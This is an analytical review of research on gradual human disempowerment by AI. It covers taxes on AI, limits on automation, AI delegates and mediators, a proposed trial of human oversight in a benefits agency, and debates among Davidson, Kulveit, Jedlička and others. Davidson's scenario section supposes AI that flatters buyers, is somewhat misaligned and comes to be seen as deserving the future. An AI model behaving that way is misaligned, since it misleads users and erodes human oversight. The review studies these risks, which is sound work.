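A weakness that matters more for gradual disempowerment is that Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption, to avoid distorting production. An accounting firm that replaced a clerk with AI would therefore pay nothing. Even if the firm did have to pay, the tax would raise much less than the payroll taxes it replaced. Employers and employees in the United States together pay payroll taxes of 15.3%, or $7,650 on a salary of $50,000. If AI did the clerk's work for $2,000 a year, a 10% tax would raise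 $200, and replacing the lost payroll tax would take a rate of about 383%. The tax might help fund public services, but at a modest rate it would hardly slow displacement. The revenue would also make governments depend on AI companies rather than on workers, as rentier states depend on oil.

No country has tried a token tax, but taxes on digital services give some idea of what would happen. When France introduced a 3% tax on large digital companies' revenue in 2019, Amazon raised its fees for French sellers by 3%. In June 2025, Canada withdrew its own tax the day before the first payments were due, because the United States had broken off trade talks over it. Irwin and colleagues discuss the danger that countries with leading AI companies could veto such taxes, and the Canadian case suggests that they could.

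### Why limits may not last

Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be temporary fixes because those who evade them gain an advantage. Limits also need wide adoption. If only some countries accept the economic cost, the strongest economies may end up being those whose people have the least influence.

Anthropic reports that business users of Claude Code who stopped approving commands by hand completed about 25% more code changes. If stopping caused the whole difference, requiring manual approval would reduce a company's output by about a fifth. But these users chose to switch and may have been more productive anyway.

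Limits on replacing workers can last when competition is weak. New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own petrol since 1949, which preserves a job that machines and customers could do. The ban survives partly because few people would cross a state line to save a few cents. A company that writes software or processes insurance claims can easily move the work somewhere without such limits.

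California's law was narrowed before it took effect. The legislature passed a broader bill in 2025, which business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed, according to Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI*. Newsom vetoed it, objecting to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools", as Elletson (2025) reported in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*. The 2026 version no longer covers hiring, promotion or independent contractors, and employers no longer have to warn workers before starting to use a system.

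Douglas thinks that red tape against gradual disempowerment is "basically doomed in the long term, and pretty crucial in the short term", and that it depends on finding barriers that are both useful and feasible. His view makes sense if people use the time that a limit gives them. For example, a rule that keeps trained staff in an office for ten years helps much more if the office spends those years learning how to check AI systems properly than if it spends them signing forms. Researchers should therefore judge a temporary limit partly by what people can do when it ends.

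### AI delegates and Greenblatt's ranking

The most ambitious way to strengthen people is to give everyone an AI delegate that pursues their interests. It could warn shareholders that they were losing control of the company's managers, or negotiate with an employer. Douglas thinks many of the dangers would be much smaller if such delegates could bargain with each other at almost no cost. Thousands of residents could then pay a factory to pollute less, which they can't do today because organising them would cost more than the cleaner air is worth.

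Greenblatt made delegates one of his three preferred interventions in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, a post that he says took about an hour and a half. He was partly responding to *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine which argues that powerful groups will lose their reason to invest in people once AI does the work. Greenblatt doubts that this would disempower all of humanity, though he thinks power could become concentrated in a much smaller group. He was proposing what he would do if he shared the worry:

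1. **Mandatory interoperability.** AI companies would have to let other organisations retrain their models, so that many providers could compete to offer a version loyal to its user. Security checks would still block uses such as designing bioweapons.
2. **AI representatives.** Everyone would have a competitive and well-aligned adviser before losing much influence.
3. **Public awareness.** Companies would be more open about what their AI can do and release new models more often, so that people could negotiate while they still have power.

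He gives lower priority to spreading AI through the economy, open-source models, redistribution, and research on aligning a whole civilisation. He approves of redistribution and keeping democracy, but thinks working on them now would achieve less. He expects aligned representatives to help with the alignment research later.

Commenters' main objection was that representatives would not be equal. One imagined having an ordinary model as an adviser while the government ran tens of thousands of copies of a much better one, and expected the government's models to persuade the adviser. Some evidence supports the objection. When Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues simulated sales between AI agents in 2025, stronger models got better deals for the people they represented.

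*My response to the alignment / AI representatives proposals* raises the more general problem that while AI still needs skilled users, companies and governments will use it better than ordinary people do, and by the time it doesn't, ordinary people will already have lost their influence. The first half of this argument is the weaker one, because AI can narrow gaps in skill. In a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that AI help raised output by about 15% on average, but by about 30% among the less experienced. The second half is harder to answer, because an AI delegate needs something to bargain with, and a person whose work nobody wants has little to offer except a vote.

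It is easier to test whether a delegate can represent someone accurately. Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and used the transcripts to build AI versions of them. The AI versions predicted participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as participants repeated their own answers two weeks later. A stricter test would have delegates vote on a local budget, show people their delegates' votes a month later, and count how many votes they would change. If the errors leaned towards positions that the model's developer favours, the delegates would weaken people's influence.

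### Can AI help groups decide?

The largest test of AI mediation is a 2024 study by Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind. In small groups, more than 5,000 people in Britain discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person wrote an opinion. A language model drafted several statements for the group, predicted how each member would rank them, and chose the one with the best combined ranking. Members then criticised the statement, and the model revised it.

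Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time. Agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points, roughly the effect of four people in a hundred changing sides on an evenly divided question. The human mediators were other participants, so the study did not test the AI against professionals. The model did not check facts, and the statements were not used in any public decision.

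AI mediation can improve conversations between people who disagree. Lisa Argyle and colleagues paired 1,574 people with opposing views on gun control for online chats, and in some pairs an AI system suggested more considerate ways for one person to phrase their messages. In those pairs, the other person found the conversation better, and opinions on gun control did not change.

A group's agreement matters only if somebody acts on it. In March 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry brought together about 450 randomly chosen citizens to discuss online scams in small video meetings with an automated moderator. Most of them supported making platforms responsible for fraudulent advertisements, and the legislature passed a law to that effect a few months later. The government may have wanted such a law anyway. A ministry could commit in advance to holding a vote on whatever citizens proposed through AI-mediated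 deliberation, and researchers could compare the results with those of ordinary consultations.

A mediator that drafts the group's statement also has some control over the group's agenda. To measure that control, researchers could give similar groups mediators with different hidden leanings and see whether the final statements differed. If the statements differed but members were equally satisfied in every group, their satisfaction would be weak evidence that a statement reflected their own views.

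Forecasting tools would help people earlier, by showing where a decision is likely to lead. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) found that people who could consult a capable AI assistant forecast 24% to 28% more accurately than a control group with a weaker model. Surprisingly, an assistant instructed to be overconfident helped about as much as a careful one.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest conditional prediction markets, in which traders bet on what will happen if a government adopts a policy. Suppose traders expect 4% unemployment if a city automates its offices and 6% if it doesn't. Automation may not be the cause of the difference, since the city might be more likely to automate during a boom. Even a good forecast would protect human influence only if the city council could still act on it, so a trial should record how often forecasts changed the council's decisions.

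### Should developers build AI that needs people?

To encourage developers to build AI that complements workers, Douglas proposes better interfaces for joint work and benchmarks that score a person and an AI system working together. The benchmarks would give companies a target to compete on.

Greenblatt objected that full automation would soon follow anyway. Douglas replied that the period when people working with AI outperform AI alone is especially valuable, and that improving people's abilities and delaying their redundancy would both lengthen it. He also thought companies aim for fully independent agents partly because that is the obvious target, so a good alternative might draw some investment away. More joint work between people and AI might also provide examples of healthy interaction that could make later AI systems friendlier to people.

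Greenblatt was not persuaded. He expected that the best way to help people do more would be to improve AI's general abilities, which would also bring full automation closer. He thought extra effort would change little, because companies already have huge incentives to make people with AI more productive, and that any delay would be minor. Douglas conceded that Greenblatt could be right and wished that somebody would work through the argument in detail.

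Research since then hasn't settled the disagreement, but some older evidence favours Greenblatt. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the person was better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. Chess went through something similar. In 2005, two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also had computers, but by the late 2010s a person could add almost nothing to the best programs. Joint play had an advantage for perhaps fifteen years, and AI is now improving much faster than chess programs did.

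But a chess player sees the whole board, while a social worker may know something about a family that nobody has written down. If that kind of knowledge is common, people could remain useful for longer than they did in chess. Measuring output would not show whether this protects their influence. A better sign that complementary AI had preserved displaced workers' bargaining power would be that firms using it lost more from a strike than firms using independent agents.

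### A trial that could start now

Human oversight is the easiest of these interventions to test, because governments already require it and have data on the results. In a hypothetical disability-benefits agency, 80 officials each decide about 50 renewals a week, and an AI system recommends whether to continue each person's payments.

The agency randomly chooses 40 officials to work as usual, reading the recommendation and then approving or changing it. The other 40 record their own decision and their reason before they see the recommendation. Some evidence supports the second method. In an experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that forcing people to think before they accepted AI advice reduced their reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, although people disliked it. The agency randomizes officials rather than cases because a habit formed on one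 case would carry over to the next.

Once a week, testers give each official a wrong recommendation on a case that two senior colleagues have already decided. The software holds back the official's decision, so the test harms no claimant. The main outcome is the share of these planted errors that officials correct in the last three months of a year, when they are used to the routine.

The agency also needs to know whether officials improve ordinary decisions. An independent panel re-decides 1,000 real cases from each group without seeing the AI's recommendation or the official's decision. Comparing both with the panel's decisions shows how often the officials were right and how often the AI alone would have been right, without letting the AI decide any real claim by itself.

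For cases with no clearly right answer, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a paper on university admissions, suggests testing only whether different scores lead to different decisions about the same person. The agency could give two officials the same file with slightly different AI scores. If their decisions followed the scores, the officials would be passing on the AI's arbitrary variation.

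The agency should publish its criteria for failure in advance. Recording a decision first would fail if officials who did so corrected fewer than half of the planted errors, or if their correction rate was not at least 15 percentage points higher than the other group's. If officials' correction rates typically vary by about 20 points around the average, chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about one in a thousand trials. Human review as a whole would fail if neither group agreed with the panel more often than the AI did.

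*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate does not prove that oversight is good, and recommends reviewing individual cases and recording how long officials spend on them. The agency should do both, because officials who expect tests might reject sound recommendations to be safe, which the panel's results would show.

If review failed, the agency could move its officials from approving renewals to hearing appeals, where they would have fewer cases, more time for each and a claimant to question. It would then have to make sure that claimants knew how to appeal and were not afraid to, since few appeals could mean either that the decisions were good or that people had given up.

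## Would societies correct the drift without a research effort?

A benefits agency that makes bad decisions will eventually hear about it from claimants, journalists or voters, even if no one has run a trial. Some researchers who worry about AI expect societies to catch gradual disempowerment in much the same way, and think their colleagues should mostly work on other dangers.

Tom Davidson made the most detailed case that societies would correct the drift on their own in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he describes as rough notes after a couple of days' thought. Davidson co-founded Forethought, a small research group that studies how to handle the arrival of very capable AI. He thinks that if AI did what its users wanted, people would stay in charge because they would own the wealth, hold the formal offices and have honest AI advisers. If machines did all the work, the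 income that once went to workers would go to the people who owned the machines. AI systems that earned wages would not grow rich, because firms could run more copies until the pay barely covered the cost of computing, and governments could tax whatever was left. AI might make most of the songs and films, but people would have the money to choose among them. People would also tend to copy neighbours who were flourishing rather than those whom AI products had harmed.

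None of this protects people who own nothing, and Davidson expects power to become much more concentrated. He objects to the further claim that everybody loses, including the owners. He guesses that this outcome, in a world that has solved technical alignment, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He offers no calculation, so the number only shows how he ranks the dangers.

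### Could owners keep pace with AI?

Davidson's economic argument relies on what Paul Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption in 2019. The assumption is that people can have their own AI follow any plan that AI systems with the same starting resources could use to gain influence. If it holds and people begin with 90% of the world's wealth, they should still have about 90% decades later, even if they don't understand any of their investments.

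One difference is that people have living expenses. Suppose every investment returns 20% a year and AI-run funds reinvest everything, while a person withdraws $20,000 at the end of each year to live on. The last column compares her savings with the balance of a fund that started with the same sum and spent nothing.

| Savings at the start | Savings after 20 years | Compared with the fund |
|---|---|---|
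| $5 million | $188 million | 98% |
| $500,000 | $15.4 million | 81% |
| $100,000 | $100,000 | 3% |
| $80,000 | Nothing, from the ninth year | 0% |

Living costs barely slow the growth of the rich owner's wealth. Someone with $500,000 falls behind early and then holds steady, because the $20,000 in living costs becomes trivial as the savings grow. This supports Davidson, who expects staying alive to be very cheap for anyone with decent savings today. But most adults in the world have less than $100,000, and in this example they run out of money.

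Davidson suggests that governments could give everyone a sum from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. Nobody would then depend on a yearly payment that the government could withhold. The person with $100,000 in the table has this arrangement. She gets $20,000 a year for life, but after 20 years she owns 3% of what she would have if she had kept pace. The scheme would protect her from absolute disempowerment but do little about relative disempowerment, unless the rules made her reinvest part of the returns.

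A lasting gap in returns would hurt the rich too. If people earned 15% a year while AI-run funds earned 20%, people's wealth would grow sixteenfold in 20 years, even before the funds' lead became obvious to them, but it would be only 43% of what they would have had at 20%. Davidson noticed that copying also fails where a vote decides the matter. A careful 1% of voters can't win by copying the majority's strategy, because that strategy depends on having the most votes.

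### Do owners control what they own?

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, a January 2025 essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, gives a reason to expect such a gap. During a technological upheaval, much of the new wealth arises in businesses that the old owners don't hold, as happened to Britain's landed aristocrats. The usual remedy is an index fund, which holds all the large listed companies in proportion to their value, but it can buy a company only after it goes public. Amazon went public in 1997 at a value of less than half a billion dollars, so ordinary savers could share in nearly all its growth. Facebook was already worth about $100 billion when it went public in 2012.

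In the comments on Davidson's notes, someone answering on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, even with an AI adviser. Another commenter replied that the rules exclude AI systems at least as strictly, which seems right. The rules explain why most savers might lose ground to insiders, which Davidson already expects, but not how the insiders would lose ground to AI.

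Kulveit replied that property rights last only while a state enforces them. Davidson asked why this would matter more than it does today, when owners already rely on the state. The answer was that people who can still work survive losing their savings, but a pensioner who loses her pension may not.

Douglas wants researchers to explain when property rights hold, instead of assuming that they will, and there are historical cases on both sides. The aristocrats kept their estates long after they lost control of the state. The English monasteries had good legal titles to land they had held for centuries, but they had no means of defending them when Henry VIII closed some 800 religious houses between 1536 and 1540 and took their property. Even this case fits Davidson's view that power would pass to fewer people, because the monasteries lost to a king and other landowners bought much of the land.

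People can also keep formal authority after losing real power. Duvenaud uses the example of kings, who went from absolute power to being figureheads, and Kulveit pointed to Britain's tax authority, which is still "His Majesty's" although the king has no say over the money. A commenter objected that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I was executed after a civil war with Parliament, James II lost his throne, and their successors gave up what remained partly because they remembered this. If kings are the right comparison, people may resist more than the word "gradual" suggests.

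### Would leaders let it happen?

Davidson finds it hardest to believe that the heads of powerful states and AI companies would lose control. He says there are only dozens of them, and that each could ask an honest AI system what was about to happen. They also deal with each other repeatedly, so a leader who cheats can expect the others to retaliate, which makes cooperation easier.

Kulveit thinks this misunderstands how institutions work. A government's AI systems would serve the government as an institution, and the people at the top would mostly approve what the systems prepared. AI that served a president personally would turn a republic into a dictatorship, which officials and citizens would resist. This is a good answer to the idea that a few dozen people control these institutions. But, as Davidson pointed out, it doesn't explain why AI loyal to a state would neglect the state's formal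 duties, such as protecting its people.

One of Kulveit's co-authors added that leaders might lose control knowingly. A leader could accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting AI have everything afterwards, and each leader who took the deal would pressure the others to do the same. Leaders who wanted to cooperate would still have to divide the gains, and no division is obviously correct. Another commenter asked why, if good advice is enough, political leaders so often listen to bad advisers now.

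Davidson then tried to build the most convincing scenario he could. In it, around 20 companies develop leading AI, and hundreds more adapt it for customers. Buyers prefer systems that flatter them, so honest ones lose customers. People come to believe that AI deserves to inherit the future, which excuses what they are already doing. Countries can't check each other's AI because each fears that an inspection would reveal its secrets. Davidson found this scenario more plausible than he had expected, though it still requires AI that is somewhat misaligned.

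He doubted that culture would change so much, partly because radical changes often happen as an older generation dies, which he didn't expect here. A commenter replied that old people usually lose influence well before they die, once they stop working and fall out of touch. If the warning is right, nearly everyone would be in that position.

### Can the research wait?

Davidson expects people to respond better once a gradual problem has started, so he thinks most of the work can wait. A coup or an AI takeover would leave people no time to respond after it began.

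A member of Forethought's team raised related doubts in March 2025, when the group announced its launch on an online forum and somebody asked whether its scope included plans to avoid gradual disempowerment. It did, but this team member was less convinced than some colleagues that the work was valuable, and thought people would probably foresee the bad scenarios and stop them, especially with AI's help. In this person's view, the more likely scenarios might be "alien" rather than particularly bad, and any bad ones among them would be especially hard to steer away from.

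The questioner replied that many people, including in the AI safety community, were not seeing the problem coming. Foresight would not be enough anyway, because these are social dilemmas, in which each party does better by carrying on regardless of what the others do. Villages that overfish a lake usually know that the fish are disappearing. The questioner also thought the argument was fallacious in form, because if everyone expects other people to work on a real problem, nobody does. The two came closest to agreeing that progress would be hard, which the questioner took as a reason to start, since the subject was neglected and might need a lot of work first.

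Whether an alien future would be bad is partly a question of values, which no indicator can settle. In *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, Collins (2026) says he has long argued for handing more decisions to machines, because research since the 1950s has shown that statistical prediction can beat human judgement in some domains. But he can also see competition pushing this until people have no part in the decisions, so someone could welcome every handover and still dislike the eventual result.

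MacAskill, another of Forethought's founders, says its team disagrees about gradual disempowerment and about how much work can wait until later. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, he argues that the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, should spread its people and money across more causes, including gradual disempowerment. Duvenaud thinks research on AI that turns on its makers is also underfunded, but that the two subjects may need somewhat different skills, in which case they would compete less for the same people.

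The case for waiting is weakest where evidence will disappear. Economists could probably build a better model of property rights in 2035 than they can now, but by then nobody will be able to measure how well officials decided benefit claims before they had AI, or how quickly a hospital's doctors could work without it. That is a good reason to record such things now, even for people who would leave most of the theory until later.

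### Will people resist?

Davidson and the people who replied to him mostly discussed whether leaders would act. Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, focuses more on the rest of society. In an August 2026 critique, he argued that societies reflect on and fight about what is happening to them, and that this produces the restraining feedback that the gradual disempowerment scenario lacks.

He describes several ways it could happen. People act on what they believe about a technology, just as depositors may empty a sound bank because of a rumour that it is failing. If they think AI is taking their jobs, they may organise against it even if the layoffs have another cause. People who feel that a machine is restricting their freedom may resist to regain it. Countries with different laws and traditions will also adopt AI at different speeds, so a loss of influence in one need not become global.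 He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations of advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development before it arrives, so that a warning could prevent the outcome it predicts.

Jedlička somewhat overstates how passive society is in the original scenario. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but expect it to be weak because AI firms can use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion. The disagreement is therefore about how strong resistance will be. If Jedlička is right, opposition should grow as AI displaces people and should keep changing how organisations use AI. Kulveit and colleagues would instead expect opposition to win less often as organisations need people less.

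Opinion surveys show discontent with AI, but not that the discontent changes anything. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Yet AI use also grew. In another Pew survey that year, about a third said they had used ChatGPT, roughly twice the share in 2023.

In 2025, calls to slow down AI development had little visible effect on the companies they addressed. Protesters went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind in September. In November, more than 1,000 Amazon employees signed an open letter against the company's "warp-speed" approach to AI. Early in 2026, Amazon announced that it would invest about $200 billion that year, roughly 50% more than in 2025, mostly in its cloud business.

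Employees have changed a company's policy, but the change didn't last. In 2018, after thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, the company let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in February 2025, and two senior executives wrote of a global competition for AI leadership. This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues would predict, since competition undid a limit that employees had won.

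Opponents of data centres have done better. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition in the United States, counted $64 billion of projects that opponents had helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025. Only $18 billion of these projects were blocked outright, and a delayed project may still go ahead. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre. The developer kept the site, which lay outside the city, and by December state regulators had approved a contract to supply it with power.

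Opposition has also changed the terms on which companies build data centres. In January 2026, Microsoft promised to pay enough for electricity that its data centres would not raise residents' bills, and to stop asking for local property tax reductions. Residents gain from these terms, but they can bargain because a data centre needs land, power and a permit in a particular place. Workers in an office that switches to AI don't have that leverage over their employer.

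The clearest successes are union contracts. The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, which Jedlička cites, ended with studios agreeing not to use AI to write or rewrite scripts. American dockworkers ratified a contract in February 2025 that bars fully automated port equipment until the contract expires. Video-game performers struck for almost eleven months and won a contract in July 2025 that requires their consent for digital copies of their voices and movements. They can suspend that consent during a strike, so companies can't use the copies to make new material.

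That clause matters more for gradual disempowerment than a pay rise would, because it protects the performers' power to strike again. But it covers only work under the union's contract, and a studio could still use a synthetic voice that doesn't copy any real person. The unions won these terms while employers still needed their members, so the contracts fit the dependence claim as well as they fit Jedlička's view.

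His historical examples show what can happen when workers are easier to replace. Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and the government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines to protect their trade. The farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in 1830 seem to have achieved more. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded, in a history of the riots that Jedlička cites, that the machines did not return on the old scale. Labour was cheap, so the machines saved farmers little money and were easy to give up. AI that did a worker's job for a small fraction of the salary would give employers much more reason to hold out.

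Jedlička offers his list of mechanisms to widen the range of scenarios, not as a predictive model. He allows that disempowerment could proceed for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupts it, and that governments could suppress the unrest and entrench the existing order. These concessions are realistic, but they make his hypothesis as hard to refute as the one he criticises, since ten years without unrest would fit both.

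Disputes over AI could provide a better test than waiting for an upheaval. Researchers could list every strike, contract negotiation and planning fight over AI since 2023, and ask raters who don't know the outcomes to judge how easily the employer or developer could have managed without its opponents. They would then record what the opponents won and whether they still had it five years later. If easily replaced workers won lasting terms about as often as the others, that would be good evidence for Jedlička. If nearly all the lasting wins went to people who were still needed, resistance would be a much weaker safeguard than he hopes.

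## Is cumulative research forming, or mostly commentary?

Research is cumulative when later studies reuse, test and correct earlier ones. For example, a list of AI disputes and their outcomes would let its compilers write one paper, but it would be much more useful if other researchers checked the ratings, added later cases and used the list to test a different claim. In commentary, each author applies the original idea to a new subject, and earlier findings don't limit what later authors can say.

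The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos drew a related distinction around 1970, between progressive and degenerating research programmes. A research programme is a series of theories that share a core. When evidence goes against it, its supporters keep the core and change other assumptions. In a progressive programme, these changes lead to predictions of new facts, some of which come true. Newton's physics, for example, let Edmond Halley predict the return of a comet decades ahead. In a degenerating programme, the changes only explain facts that other people have already found. Lakatos thought Marxism had become degenerating. Its supporters had expected workers in industrial countries to get poorer and revolution to start there, and when neither happened, they explained why.

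Lakatos wanted critics to be lenient with young programmes, and gradual disempowerment has been a named hypothesis only since January 2025. So it is fair to look not only for surprising predictions but also for what usually comes before them: shared measures, repeated studies, results that made somebody revise a claim, and a commitment of people and money.

### Has the hypothesis predicted anything new?

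The core hypothesis is that institutions serve people partly because they need people, and that AI will remove that need. Labour's share of income is the best candidate for a successful prediction, since Kulveit and colleagues expected it to fall and the American share reached a record low in 2026. But the American share had been falling since 2000, so extending the trend would have given the same prediction. Lakatos counted a prediction as new only if rival theories did not already make it.

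Duvenaud told Wiblin that he saw a 70% to 80% chance that almost everything he values will have been destroyed by 2100. That figure includes faster catastrophes as well as gradual disempowerment, and nobody could score it in time to improve the theory. A question on the prediction market Manifold has an earlier deadline: *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* It comes from a Forecasting Research Institute study that looked for the questions AI experts found most informative about catastrophic risk, and traders put the chance at 34%. But a "no" in 2030 would be only weak evidence against the view that the loss will take decades.

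Duvenaud has been working on a way to produce forecasts that researchers can check. He, Alec Radford, who helped to create OpenAI's GPT models, and others set out to train a language model only on text written up to 1930. The plan has three steps:

1. Ask the model how likely it finds real headlines from 1940.
2. Adjust the method of asking until the model scores well.
3. Use the same method on a model trained on text up to 2025, and ask about 2035.

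The method could cover events that no indicator tracks. However, the people who adjust it know what happened in the 1940s, so they may unintentionally tune it to that decade. And machines have not replaced most human thought in any decade since 1930, so a method that works on the past could fail on the question they care about.

### What do the papers that cite the 2025 paper do?

The website Longterm Wiki gives an undated count of 49 works that cite the 2025 paper. The table groups 14 preprints that cite the paper, released between March 2025 and August 2026, by main method. The preprints are a convenience sample, sorted and counted for this reference.

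Some of the conceptual papers are about the hypothesis itself. In *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), Krook extended it to skills such as critical thinking and social care, and argued that the greatest danger is people becoming more like machines. Other papers are about different subjects. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies a safety engineering method to AI, *Dark Speculation* (2025) is about combining qualitative and quantitative analysis of AI risk, and *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) criticises a way of testing AI agents. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) mentions gradual disempowerment in a footnote.

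| Kind | Number | Works |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 10 | Krook; Jedlička; *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*; *Memetic Capture*; *Reframing AI Loss of Control*; *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*; *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*; *Dark Speculation*; *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*; *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* |
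| Formal | 1 | *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* |
| Empirical | 2 | Sharma and colleagues; a study of conference position papers |
| Intervention | 1 | Irwin and colleagues |

The second empirical paper, *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (2026), examines position papers at two machine-learning conferences, so it adds no evidence on disempowerment. The study of Claude conversations is therefore the only one of the 14 that collected data on people, and two of the original authors supervised it.

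Even if the sample were random, the conceptual share of all citing works could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. Sorting the papers also involves judgement, because the policy myopia paper includes a simulation. The sample left out some relevant work too. Adding Liu and colleagues' experiments on persistence and the RAND model of voting coalitions would bring the totals to three empirical papers and two formal ones, still far fewer than the conceptual papers.

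Conceptual papers are quicker to write than experiments, so it is normal for them to be the majority early on. But later papers often treat the hypothesis as established and build on it. Irwin and colleagues, for instance, support their token tax with the comparison to rentier states, and write of countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman that "most of their citizens live in abject poverty". This is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments give citizens substantial benefits. If they had used the disputed findings on oil and democracy, they would have had to weaken their argument.

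### Two extensions: policy myopia and memetic capture

Sahoo's two papers add to the research by extending its concepts. Policy myopia is governments' tendency to attend to visible crises and neglect slower dangers. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* argues that AI would make this worse, that institutions would lose the analysts who could plan ahead, and that AI systems would keep applying values from the year they were specified. It also argues that once a society's capacity to deliberate fell below a threshold, rebuilding it would require more resources than any institution would choose to commit.

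In Sahoo's simulation of this process, human capacity reached the threshold in 15 to 20 years without countermeasures, and in 25 to 35 years when people could contest decisions and governments had to give some attention to neglected problems. These figures follow from assumed equations, which the paper doesn't fit to data on any real institution. A version that started from data such as the number of forecasters a finance ministry employed each year could be tested and found wrong. The paper also cites Sharma and colleagues to support its claim that the mechanisms reinforce each other across institutions, but that study did not cover institutions.

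*Memetic Capture* by Sahoo defines memetic capture as a process in which AI displaces people from producing, choosing and passing on culture until culture no longer mainly serves them and they can no longer recognise the displacement. Including this inability to recognise the displacement in the definition makes the claim hard to refute. The paper's case study is the Bing persona Sydney, which Kulveit and colleagues had already used.

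The paper's policy proposals are more specific. If any part of Sahoo's cultural index fell by more than a set number of points within a year, this would trigger a regulatory review, and the company that deployed the AI would bear the burden of proof. Sahoo does not give the number. Citizens' assemblies in each jurisdiction would also help set the weights of the index's four parts. This is reasonable if the index is a tool of local government, but it would prevent the index from serving as a shared measure, because a score of 0.6 in Brazil and 0.6 in Japan would mean different things.

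### Do researchers share measures and test each other's results?

Researchers already use the word "disempowerment" for several different quantities. Sharma and colleagues count conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* instead defines an index for one person at time t:

Dis(t) = V(alone) − E[V(t)].

V(alone) is what the person could have achieved at the outset without the AI adviser. E[V(t)] is what they can now expect, valued by their original goals. Someone who could have reached 10 alone and now expects 7 has an index of 3. If good advice raises their expected outcome to 12, the index is −2, which counts as a gain. Sharma and colleagues might still classify the same person's conversations as potentially disempowering, because the person has let the AI make their moral judgements.

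*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* proposes rules for combining individuals' power into a total for a population. Moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must raise the total. Adding a person with unlimited power must leave it unchanged, because the measure is meant to detect people who lack power. A researcher worried about dictators would want a measure that responds directly to such a person, but this one would change only once the newcomer reduced what others could do.

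*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) comes closest to simulating the feared outcome in which each AI system does what its user wants while other people lose influence. An AI assistant helps one person in a small grid world shared with a bystander. When the assistant could intervene directly, the bystander lost power in 96% of the generated settings if the assistant tried to infer its user's goal and help with it, and in 27% if it maximised the user's own empowerment instead. A more capable assistant did not always do more harm. No one has yet connected these results to observations of people, for example by checking whether tenants do worse when landlords get AI assistants.

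Several of these measures may be good, but none of the studies reports its results using another's measures. The two papers on human power metrics, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* and the 2026 paper on a fair objective, come closest to cumulative research because they share a definition of power.

The Gradual Disempowerment Index was supposed to provide a common measure. Duvenaud said in August 2025 that Deger Turan, a co-author of the original paper who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus, was trying to build it with others. Duvenaud said this would be hard because they have to define what it means for a group to want something, and then estimate what would have happened if the group had wanted something else.

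The index does not seem to have appeared. Metaculus lists three indexes, on the spread of AI, readiness for AGI in 2030 and threats to American democracy, but none on disempowerment. It has also published forecasts about jobs, including a possible fall in overall employment by 2035, which Frazier and Turan (2026) discussed in *Scaling Laws*, but these concern displacement rather than disempowerment. The independent website *Tracking AI Influence* collects indicators of gradual disempowerment, but by its own description they show AI's influence over society, and Krueger's objection to measures of AI use applies to them.

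Repeating studies would be an easier start than building an index. Nobody appears to have repeated the Claude study on another company's assistant. Outsiders can't reanalyse Anthropic's private conversations, but they could apply the same four-step method to WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations that ChatGPT users agreed to share. If the rates were similar, the findings would no longer depend on one company's data and one company's model as the judge.

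The July 2025 workshop that Duvenaud and three of his co-authors organised came closest to making somebody revise a claim. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, presented work with Allan Dafoe arguing that competition sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly. *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* reports that Liam Patell of GovAI, a research organisation, replied with a model in which a stable outcome that preserves welfare exists when only two states compete. One possible explanation, which may not be Patell's, is that two states can watch each other and respond when either cuts welfare to get ahead, while each of fifty states has little reason to respond.

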